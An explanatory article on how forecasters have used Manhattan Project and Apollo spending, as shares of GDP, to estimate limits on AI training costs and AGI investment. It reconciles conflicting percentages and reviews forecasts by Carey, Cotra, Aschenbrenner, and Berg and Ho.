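# Manhattan Project and Apollo spending as benchmarks for forecasting AGI investment

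## What the two programs cost and where the percentages come from

Since 2018, forecasters have used two US government programs to estimate how much money might go into building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs during World War II, and the Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Forecasters usually calculate what fraction of the US economy each program took up, then apply that fraction to today's economy. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, used both programs as models for an all-out sprint to AGI and arrived at a budget of roughly $80 billion a year.

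These calculations use GDP share, which is spending in one year divided by gross domestic product, the value of everything the economy produced that year. A program's peak-year share is its GDP share in its most expensive year, which can be well above its share in an average year. Much of the disagreement among the published percentages comes from confusing peak-year share, average-year share and total cost. A forecaster who reasons from the two programs is treating them as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to predict from.

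### The congressional figures

Stine (2009) compared the two programs for the US Congress in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, when the question was whether to fund energy research on a similar scale. Deborah Stine was a science policy specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Her report does not discuss AI.

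According to Stine, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, far above an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fiscal years 1960 to 1973. Each program's spending reached 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. As a share of annual federal outlays, spending peaked at 1.0% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo.

The two programs took the same share of GDP, but Apollo's share of federal outlays was about twice as large because the government was much smaller relative to the economy than it had been during the war. The Manhattan Project's spending was 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of outlays, which implies that total outlays were about 40% of GDP. The same arithmetic for Apollo gives about 18%. The wartime figure is plausible, since defense took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War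 Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020).

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) attributes about 80% of the $1.89 billion that the project had cost by the end of 1945 to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three-quarters of the total was "plant" cost, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases. Construction comes before operation, which probably helps explain why so much of the spending fell in one year. Apollo's largest item was also hardware, the Saturn V rockets, at $6.4 billion.

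### Apollo at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.8%

Other writers give higher peaks for Apollo. The differences come mostly from the numerator, because some writers count only Apollo spending and others count all of NASA's.

Stine puts NASA's funding in fiscal 1966, the peak year, at $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. US GDP in 1966 was about $815 billion, so Apollo's $3.0 billion was 0.37% of GDP, which rounds to Stine's 0.4%. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, divided NASA's full $4.5 billion by the same GDP to get 0.55%, reported as about 0.5%.

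*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 0.8% as the share of GDP that went to NASA at Apollo's peak. Berg and Ho don't show how they calculated this figure. On a GDP of $815 billion, 0.8% would be about $6.5 billion, far more than the $4.5 billion in Stine and Carey.

A blog post by the investor Tunguz lists Apollo in 1966 at $59 billion in 2025 dollars and 0.7% of GDP. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1966, so the figure before adjusting for inflation must be about $5.9 billion. That is twice what Apollo received, so it has to be a figure for all of NASA, most likely the agency's outlays. Carey's $4.5 billion comes from a table of appropriations, which are Congress's permissions to spend. Outlays are the cash the Treasury pays out, some of it under permissions from earlier years, so the two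 can differ widely in any one year.

Dividing $5.9 billion by $815 billion gives 0.72%, still short of 0.8%. The GDP figure may explain the rest of the gap. Fiscal 1966 ran from July 1965 to June 1966, when the economy was somewhat smaller than over calendar 1966, and the share rounds to 0.8% if GDP was below about $785 billion. This explanation is a reconstruction, but its assumptions are ordinary.

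| Spending counted, 1966 | Amount | Share of $815 billion | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo only | $3.0 billion | 0.37% | 0.4% (Stine) |
| NASA, appropriations table | $4.5 billion | 0.55% | about 0.5% (Carey) |
| NASA, probably outlays | about $5.9 billion | 0.72% | 0.7% (Tunguz), 0.8% (Berg and Ho) |

For a claim about Apollo, 0.4% is the figure to use. The higher figures are defensible if they are labeled as spending on the American civilian space effort. Sources also differ slightly on what counts as Apollo. NASA has published another total of $25.4 billion, and Stine suspects that the accounts differ over whether to include the first studies, the Skylab space station and the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight with the Soviet Union. *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) gives a range of about $21.8 billion to $25 billion. These differences change the total by less than a third,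 while counting all NASA spending instead of Apollo alone can double the peak-year share.

### The Manhattan Project at 0.4% and 1%

Published shares for the Manhattan Project run from 0.4% to about 1%, and the top of that range rests on a mistake. Seeing the mistake requires year-by-year spending figures, which *It's a Trap* (Feinstein, 2015) provides. It is a joke paper on the finances of the Death Star in *Star Wars*, but its numbers for the bomb project are serious, and it uses them to model how a giant weapon's costs spread over time. Feinstein credits the total to Hewlett and Anderson's history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which is also Stine's source.

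| Year | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16.1 million | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $344.6 million | 0.16% |
| 1944 | $939.4 million | 0.41% |
| 1945 | $610.3 million | 0.27% |
| 1946 | $281.0 million | 0.14% |
| All five years | $2,191.4 million | 0.21% |

Feinstein states GDP in 1945 dollars, which changes the shares slightly, but not enough to matter. With the 1944 GDP of $220 billion that other authors use, the peak share is 0.43%. Spending in the first four years adds up to within about 1% of Wellerstein's $1.89 billion.

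No single year's spending came near 1% of GDP, but the five-year total does if it is divided by one year's GDP. The full $2.19 billion is 0.96% of 1945's GDP of $228 billion, and the rounded $2 billion is 0.88%. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) makes this calculation, with the caution that the money was "of course spread over several years". Retellings tend to omit that caution. Carey describes 1% as peak spending, but the passage Carey quotes in support, from a 2017 study of AI and national security by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, is about the project's "three-year cost" as a share of 1945 GDP.

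Tunguz's table has the same problem. It lists the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars and 0.9% of GDP, and Tunguz describes every entry as spending in a single peak year. The same post converts $63 billion of defense spending in 1944 to $1,152 billion today, a factor of about 18. At that rate, $36 billion today equals about $2 billion then, which was the cost of the entire project rather than of one year.

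The error can more than double a forecast. With US GDP at about $30.5 trillion in 2025, a 0.9% share is about $275 billion, while a 0.4% share is $122 billion. The two programs' peak-year shares were about equal, but comparing 1% for the Manhattan Project with 0.5% for Apollo makes the bomb look twice as expensive relative to GDP. Dividing Apollo's whole cost by one year's GDP in the same way would give 2.4%, more than double the figure for the bomb.

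A note under the main table in Stine's report wrongly gives 1946, the year after the war ended, as the year Manhattan funding peaked. In Feinstein's figures, 1946 ranks fourth of the five years, with less than a third of 1944's spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also gives 1944 as the peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at $100 million a month by the middle of that year.

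The error seems to be only in the note, so the 0.4% figure still holds. Stine's 0.4% cannot have come from 1946, when spending was only 0.14% of GDP, but it matches the 0.41% for 1944. The other percentage also fits, because if 1.0% of outlays equaled 0.4% of GDP, total outlays were about 40% of GDP, a level that requires a government on a full war footing.

### Today's prices and today's economy

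Two common ways of converting an old cost to present terms give very different figures for the Manhattan Project. Adjusted for inflation, the whole project cost $36 billion, according to Tunguz. Berg and Ho instead apply its peak-year share of the economy to the 2025 economy and get $122 billion for a single year. The first figure makes the project look like something one large company could pay for, while the second makes it look like a national mobilization.

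The smaller figure covers the whole project and the larger one covers a single year, so comparing them understates the gap. For 1944 alone, the $939 million spent comes to about $17 billion at today's prices, or $122 billion as the same share of today's economy. This sevenfold difference is due to economic growth. Prices have risen about 18-fold since 1944, but the economy in dollar terms has grown more than 130-fold because it also produces much more.

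The inflation-adjusted figure is roughly what it would cost to buy the same steel, labor and electricity again. The GDP share measures how much of the country's output went to each program, which is closer to what a forecaster needs when estimating how much a government or an industry could spend.

Inflation adjustment also depends on the choice of price index. Stine converts $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, a factor of 10. Brookings converts $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, a factor of about 11.4. Prices did not fall between 1996 and 2008, so the factors differ because the indexes do. Wellerstein, using an index based on the cost of production labor, gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars. A GDP share avoids this problem because spending and GDP can both be measured in the same year's dollars.

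The usual figure of 0.4% also has a weakness, because it depends on which year's GDP is used. US GDP rose from about $100 billion in 1940 to about $220 billion in 1944 as the country armed. The 0.4% is correct for 1944, but it measures spending against an economy that the war had already more than doubled in dollar terms. The same spending would be about 0.9% of 1940 GDP.

### What money leaves out

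Stine's report also compares the two programs with federal energy research on three points besides funding: the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal, and who the customer was. Stine did not think funding alone settled whether the programs were good models for anything else.

Both programs were responses to foreign threats. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and politicians could count on public support for the war even though the project was secret. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, wrote that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank check in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Apollo's funding had to be won publicly. Gisler and Sornette describe President Kennedy as put off by the cost of a Moon landing until April 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba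 failed. By July, Congress had authorized a space budget 60% higher than the one President Eisenhower had requested in January.

Each program also had one goal that anyone could check. The Manhattan Project had to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. (NASA formally listed five goals for Apollo, including preeminence in space, but Stine treats the landing as the one that mattered.) Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted: diversifying the country's energy sources, producing technology that would cover its costs, and protecting the environment.

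The government was both the funder and the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. Stine expected the success of energy technology, by contrast, to depend heavily on whether private customers would want it. Partly for that reason, Stine warned that the two programs might be of limited use as guides to energy policy, even where they offered a useful analogy for funding.

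## 2018 to 2022: a ceiling on the cost of one training run

Forecasters first used the two programs to estimate when AI training would become too expensive to keep growing at its recent pace. A training run is the single long computation that produces an AI model. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the largest run used 300,000 times as much computing power as the largest six years earlier, which meant a doubling about every three and a half months. Two months later, Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to sustain that growth.

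### Carey's calculation

The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's AI lab DeepMind. Carey put its cost at about $10 million including preliminary experiments, though the final run alone may have cost about $3 million. Doubling every 3.5 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. But computing was getting cheaper by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

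The US government was probably the richest possible buyer. Carey took the inflated 1% share for the Manhattan Project as the most the government might spend on one AI experiment, or $200 billion.

Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 4.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By Carey's unrounded figures, each order of magnitude takes 1.13 to 1.39 years, so the full increase takes 4.9 to 6.0 years. A single experiment would have cost $200 billion some time between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and the trend would have had to stop.

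Carey makes a small error in the growth figures by treating 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude by which computing power grew each year. It is the number of years computing power took to grow tenfold. With the correction, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reaches $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years. Using 0.4% of GDP instead of 1% also makes little difference, since it lowers the ceiling to $80 billion, which the cost reaches about half a year sooner.

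Companies had a separate limit of $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. That is a tenth of the government's limit, but costs were growing so fast that companies would reach their limit only a little more than a year sooner, after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. This company limit sets the low end of Carey's overall conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. The ten-year end assumes a government buyer, slower growth in cost, and specialized chips that make computing 1,000 times cheaper, which adds about four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee to expect five more years of the trend. Carey called that bold, since companies would have dropped out by then.

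Even under this ceiling, a company that stayed on the trend until spending reached $20 billion could run an experiment with about 7,000 times the computing used for AlphaGo Zero. By a mid-range estimate, that would be enough to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which Carey took as one guess at what AGI might need. Simulating the whole evolution of the brain would stay out of reach for decades.

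The trend broke almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million. Returning to the trend would have taken a run about 100 times as large, costing roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Carey had called the limits upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop sooner, so the slowdown does not refute the argument. But it happened so far below even the company limit that it provides no evidence on whether 1% of GDP was the right ceiling.

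### Two more calculations in 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the old trend line again in *AI and Compute*. They calculated that a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would cost more than $450 million to train at Google's cloud prices. If that cost then doubled every 3.4 months, it would pass the cost of the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) in October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and the Apollo program in October 2024, and it would exceed US GDP in June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP in May 2027.

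Their figure for Apollo is wrong. They give its annual cost as 2.2% of GDP, which was about $450 billion when they wrote, and cite Stine, but Stine's 2.2% is Apollo's share of federal outlays. Stine's figure for its share of GDP is 0.4%, or about $82 billion. The trend line reaches $82 billion around February 2024, so correcting the more than fivefold error moves the date only eight months earlier.

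Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. Besides cost, they cited the supply of chips, since by the end of 2025 a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. They also noted that developers were already struggling to split models across thousands of chips. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications, and less on enormous training runs.

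Another group of researchers repeated Carey's calculation the same year with a larger set of models, in which computing power had doubled every six months instead of every 3.5 months. At that pace, if computing gets ten times cheaper every 12 years, the cost of a training run takes 8.3 years to grow by the same 4.3 orders of magnitude. They gave this scenario, their most pessimistic, a weight of 75%. In two other scenarios the price of computing falls faster, and the trend lasts 12 years (weighted at 20%) or 18 years (5%). They presented the results as projections of past trends, not predictions.

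The slower trend has held up well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the largest training runs at four to five times a year, a doubling every five to six months. Lohn and Musser's line required more than elevenfold growth a year, so they were right that it could not last, but they were wrong to expect developers to turn away from sheer computing power. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and private companies built them faster than governments or universities did.

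### Cotra's spending cap

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, used the 1% figure as one input to a much larger forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the economy would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. The "anchors" are guesses about how many FLOP, or single arithmetic steps, this training would take, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. How many FLOP a developer can afford depends on the price per FLOP and on willingness to spend, which is the most that any company or government would pay for one training run.

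Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years. She based the doubling time on what companies might be able to raise by 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a large technology company could perhaps borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion against its market value. Cotra guessed that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final run.

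Growth could not go on at that rate forever, so Cotra capped the cost of a run at 1% of the GDP of the richest country and let that GDP grow by 3% a year. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, which makes the cap $243 billion in 2025. If *t* is the number of years after 2025, spending meets the cap when

$1 billion × 2^(*t*/2) = $243 billion × 1.03^*t*

which gives *t* = 17.3, or 2042. Other caps give these dates:

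| Cap, as a share of GDP | When spending reaches it | Cost of one run then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2039 | about $150 billion |
| 1% | 2042 | about $410 billion |
| 3% | late 2045 | about $1.35 trillion |

The choice of cap has even less effect on the date of transformative AI. In Cotra's model, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every 2 to 3.5 years. At those rates, it takes less than two years to make up for a budget 2.5 times smaller. A cap of 0.4% would therefore move a forecast of 2050 to about 2052, and a cap of 3% would move it to about 2048.

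In Part 4 of her report, Cotra assumes that spending on one training run could reach about 1% of GDP. She justifies this in a single sentence, anchoring on the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

Both percentages look too high. Feinstein's yearly shares for the Manhattan Project add up to about 1%. A figure of 1.7% implies a GDP of about $129 billion, far below GDP in 1944. By Stine's figures, Apollo spending never exceeded 0.4% of GDP in a year, so four years could total at most 1.6%. Even all of NASA's spending, at its highest published share, would total only 3.2% over four years.

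The 1% also covers only the final training run, while the Manhattan Project and Apollo were whole programs. Cotra thought a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run. If the run took 1% of GDP, the project would take 2% to 10%, which is more than the entire Manhattan Project cost even by Cotra's own figure. So 1% for the run alone is a generous limit to draw from the two programs.

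### The debate on the draft

When Cotra shared a draft online, a reader questioned the use of national GDP, since the companies likely to train such a model operate worldwide and may depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The reader estimated that switching to world GDP would allow at most two or three more doublings, or another four to six years of growth. The reader also noted that Alphabet, which has no army or welfare system to pay for, might put a larger fraction of its resources into AI than a government could. But Alphabet would have fewer resources, and the reader guessed that the net result would still be around 1% of GDP.

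Cotra had considered basing the ceiling on world GDP, but thought that would call for a smaller percentage, because coordination is weaker across the world than within a nation-sized entity. National GDP also offered more past cases to compare.

In the same reply, Cotra suggested that a forecaster could set the limit without relying on past programs. The forecaster would estimate how much value a transformative model would create worldwide, how much of it the developer would keep, and how large that developer would be, then work out what a rational firm would invest. The reader answered that some of the money might come from philanthropy or a desire to explore, and that spending could therefore exceed the rational amount. Cotra thought firms were more likely to spend too little, since the profits could be unprecedented while the capital they could raise was limited. Unlike a fixed share of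 GDP, the limit this method produces rises when developers have reason to expect more revenue.

A later critic pointed out that the cap limits dollars, not computing power. Nvidia was charging about $33,000 for its H100 chip, and the critic thought it could break even at $1,500. A government that forced prices down could buy far more computing power with 1% of GDP than a company paying the market price.

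### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts, mostly on catastrophic risks. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run in 2024 would cost $35 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Only about 30 of the 80 superforecasters answered the question. The experts' median was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters expected little growth after 2024. Their medians imply that the cost would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million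 in 2050.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect. At the superforecasters' growth rate, a run would not cost 1% of GDP until late in the 22nd century, so the cap had no effect. (Hadshar gives Cotra's own doubling time as 2.5 years instead of two, which would mean spending reaches the cap in about 2047.) With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave it 3.75%.

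Forecasters who gave low estimates mostly multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor. They argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that developers were short of training text. Forecasters who gave high estimates looked at company budgets and the share of GDP spent on past megaprojects, as Cotra had.

One team cited Carey's post as a reason to expect lower spending, noting that the trend would have passed the budgets of the biggest companies by 2023 or 2024. That is a reason to expect slower growth, but not a ceiling near $35 million, because Carey's limit for companies was more than 500 times higher.

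### What the largest runs have cost

The $35 million forecast for the end of 2024 was too low even for 2023, when the largest run cost $60 million by the Epoch AI estimate that Hadshar uses for comparison. Spending also grew much faster than the tournament's forecasters thought likely. The superforecasters' range for growth in spending was 6.4% to 11% a year, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by about 140% a year since 2016. That cost includes hardware only in proportion to the share of its useful life that a run takes up.

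Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive run by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates carry substantial uncertainty, but they put the 2026 cost at about the level that the superforecasters' medians implied for 2050.

Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 was too high, and Cotra had already called it less likely in 2022, after technology stocks fell. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, overestimated by more. In 2024 Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. Even a $1 billion run would equal about 0.003% of US GDP, less than a hundredth of the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year.

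Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) nevertheless judges that Cotra was close on willingness to spend. It uses the term for companies' overall spending on AI chips and data centers, which is broader than the cost of one run. It attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra had assumed.

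Developers' whole budgets now far exceed the cost of one training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final run as only the last step, after developers have paid for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Developers also need computing power to serve their customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about twice the limit that Carey set for a company's largest experiment. The most expensive known run has cost less than a twentieth of that limit.

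## 2024 to 2025: a precedent for larger spending and a budget for a national project

Carey and Cotra had used the two programs to estimate when growth in AI spending would have to slow. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used them in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* to argue that spending could still grow much further. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that American companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centers and power plants before the end of the decade. He had a financial interest, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

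### The forecast and its precedents

Aschenbrenner makes the argument about money in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one training run. Aschenbrenner priced the whole cluster, while earlier forecasters mostly priced only the run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months and a developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. By this measure, GPT-4 needed about $500 million of equipment, compared with the $100 million often cited for its training.

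If the computing power of the largest cluster kept growing about threefold a year, that cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost about 3% of US GDP, three times Cotra's cap for one training run, though a cluster can serve many runs over several years. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI.

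Total investment would be higher than the cost of the largest cluster, since several companies would build their own clusters and many chips would be used to serve customers. Aschenbrenner guessed that total investment would double every year. The GDP shares below are his figures divided by 2025 US GDP of $30.5 trillion.

| Year | World AI investment | Share of 2025 US GDP | Power needed, as a share of 2024 US electricity output |
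|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 0.5% | 1–2% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | 1.6% | 5% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | 6.6% | 20% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | 26% | 100% |

On this path, investment reaches $1 trillion a year in 2027. To show that spending this much was possible, Aschenbrenner listed precedents, starting with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Their peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $100 billion a year today, which he called "surprisingly small". The other entries are much bigger, but he gave some as yearly rates and others as totals over many years. Converting them to yearly averages makes them easier to compare. The wartime averages below assume four years of borrowing.

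| Precedent | As Aschenbrenner gives it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | below 0.4% |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | about 40% of GDP in total | about 4% |
| US borrowing, World War II | over 60% of GDP in total | over 15% |
| British, French and German borrowing, World War I | over 100% of GDP each | over 25% |
| All investment in China | over 40% of GDP every year for two decades | over 40% |

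He also mentioned the trillions going into the green transition and the nearly $1 trillion, in today's dollars, that telecom companies invested from 1996 to 2001.

### How far the precedents reach

A past program can prove that a level of spending is possible, but it can't rule out a government spending more on something it wants more. In that respect, Aschenbrenner's use of the programs as a precedent is sounder than Carey's argument, which treated the highest share on record as the most a government might spend.

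The Manhattan Project and Apollo are precedents only for spending up to their own level, 0.4% of GDP, which is far below the 3% that $1 trillion a year would represent. The precedent that supports spending on that scale is British railways, where private investment averaged about 4% of GDP for a decade. The Manhattan Project and Apollo mainly show that even famous national efforts were small by comparison.

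The precedents give much less support to $8 trillion in 2030. Even if US GDP grew by 4.5% a year until then, $8 trillion would be 21% of it. Only the wartime borrowing and China's total investment come near that level. The borrowing paid for wars that threatened the survival of some of the borrowers, and China's total covers everything the country builds, including homes, roads and factories. Aschenbrenner did not claim that the list justified $8 trillion. He wrote in a note that more than $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AGI greatly sped up economic growth, with fast-growing countries as the reference class. That may be right, but it assumes that AGI has already arrived and is raising growth, so it is little help in forecasting the spending that would come first.

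The 3% figure also compares investment by the whole world with the GDP of the United States alone. World GDP is roughly $110 trillion, so $1 trillion would be less than 1% of it and $8 trillion about 7%. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a note on electricity that not all of the investment would be in the United States. Using world GDP helps his case, because it makes the forecast less extreme.

Comparing one project with a whole industry is a harder problem to fix. Congress and the president set Apollo's budget and could have ended the program. An industry's spending is the sum of separate decisions by dozens of companies, each responding partly to the others, and the total can rise well past what any one of them would be willing to spend. A single cluster or one company's program would be a fairer match for the Manhattan Project.

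Stargate, a data-center venture announced in January 2025, is one candidate. OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms committed $500 billion to it over four years. An article in The New Atlantis rounded this down to $100 billion a year and said this was about what the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost at its peak today. The unrounded figure is $125 billion a year, or 0.41% of 2025 GDP. So within eight months of Aschenbrenner's essays, a private venture had announced a budget equal to either program's peak-year share of GDP, although announcing a budget is much easier than spending it. On whether ten times as much was possible, the article's answer was "Probably so". It assumed that AGI would require $1 trillion a year, well above Aschenbrenner's guess.

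The list is also weak because it includes only things that governments or investors did pay for on a huge scale. It leaves out projects like the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress canceled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Even a successful program could lose funding, as NASA did before the first Moon landing. The 40% figure also doesn't show that the British railway boom ended in a crash.

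One example is enough to show that an economy can put 3% of its output into one technology, so these omissions do not affect that conclusion. They matter a great deal for estimating how likely such spending is, because a forecaster would need to know how many technologies raised similar hopes and never got the money. The list does not include that information.

Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that the precedents need only show that the spending is possible. The rest of his argument depends on expected revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. By extending that pace, a method he called very naive, he estimated that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. He also noted that if a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers bought a $100-a-month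 AI add-on, it would bring in about $140 billion a year. A larger potential source of revenue was the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay white-collar workers each year. He expected companies to keep increasing their investment as long as each round paid off.

This reply improves the debate by making it about revenue, which forecasters can track from quarter to quarter. But the Manhattan Project and Apollo have almost no bearing on that question, because neither had to earn back its cost. They are more relevant to Aschenbrenner's fallback argument that national security could motivate a government project even if revenue disappointed. The precedent for such a project, though, is 0.4% of GDP, or about an eighth of the $1 trillion he was defending.

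### What 0.8% of GDP would buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how large a training run a US national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, that the private sector's AI chips would come under one organization, and that spending on computing would reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. This gives a budget of $122 billion a year at 0.4% of GDP, or $244 billion at NASA's 0.8%.

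Berg and Ho used the larger budget for three years. Their calculation is short enough to follow in full:

1. One-fifth of the money goes to things other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year for hardware.
2. Nvidia's H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, so the first year's money buys 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
3. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing power. Three years of purchases therefore provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much as the first year alone, or 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
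4. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed.
5. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho call this about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but using their own figure for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), it is about 5,700 times. The result is proportional to the budget, so a budget of 0.4% of GDP would allow a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still about 2,800 times GPT-4's compute.

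They then checked the result using Nvidia's sales. They estimated that the United States had $99 billion of hardware suitable for AI training, based on Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2023 and 2024, the US share of the world's AI computing power, and depreciation over four years. Extending the sales trend added an average of about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, and they estimated that a 100-day run on that many chips would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

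Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the largest run at the time. They don't explain how they chose it, but it lies between the two estimates. It is also close to the total for 27 million H100s under the assumptions in the first calculation, which is about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

### Power and time

According to Berg and Ho, a cluster that size would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They thought the project could get enough power. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to speed up construction or take power from existing plants.

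The power estimate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Dividing 7.4 gigawatts by 27 million H100 equivalents gives about 270 watts each. Aschenbrenner allowed 1,000 watts, and the H100 servers Berg and Ho start from draw about 1,275 watts per chip. Some of the gap is reasonable, because they assume that new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. But they also list 40% utilization among their power assumptions. If they reduced the power in proportion to utilization, their estimate is too low, because a chip running at 40% of its maximum speed still draws most of its full power. At Aschenbrenner's 1,000 watts, the cluster would need 27 gigawatts, three times the new gas capacity.

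The schedule is tight as well. Three annual budgets starting in July 2025 would last until mid-2028, but a 100-day training run would have to start in September 2027 to finish by the end of that year. The project could meet that date only by taking over chips that companies already owned or had on order. Berg and Ho add that developers need time for trial runs before a very large one, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than expected.

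They list other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might both prompt the government to start the project and cut off its supply of chips. A sudden increase in demand would raise prices. They assume ample money and political support throughout, and neither recommend a project nor predict one.

### Money or pooling

The project's budget was $244 billion a year, close to the roughly $230 billion implied by the existing trend in private purchases. A government that spent the same share of GDP as NASA did in the 1960s would therefore only match what American companies were on course to spend without it. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, it would spend about half as much as those companies.

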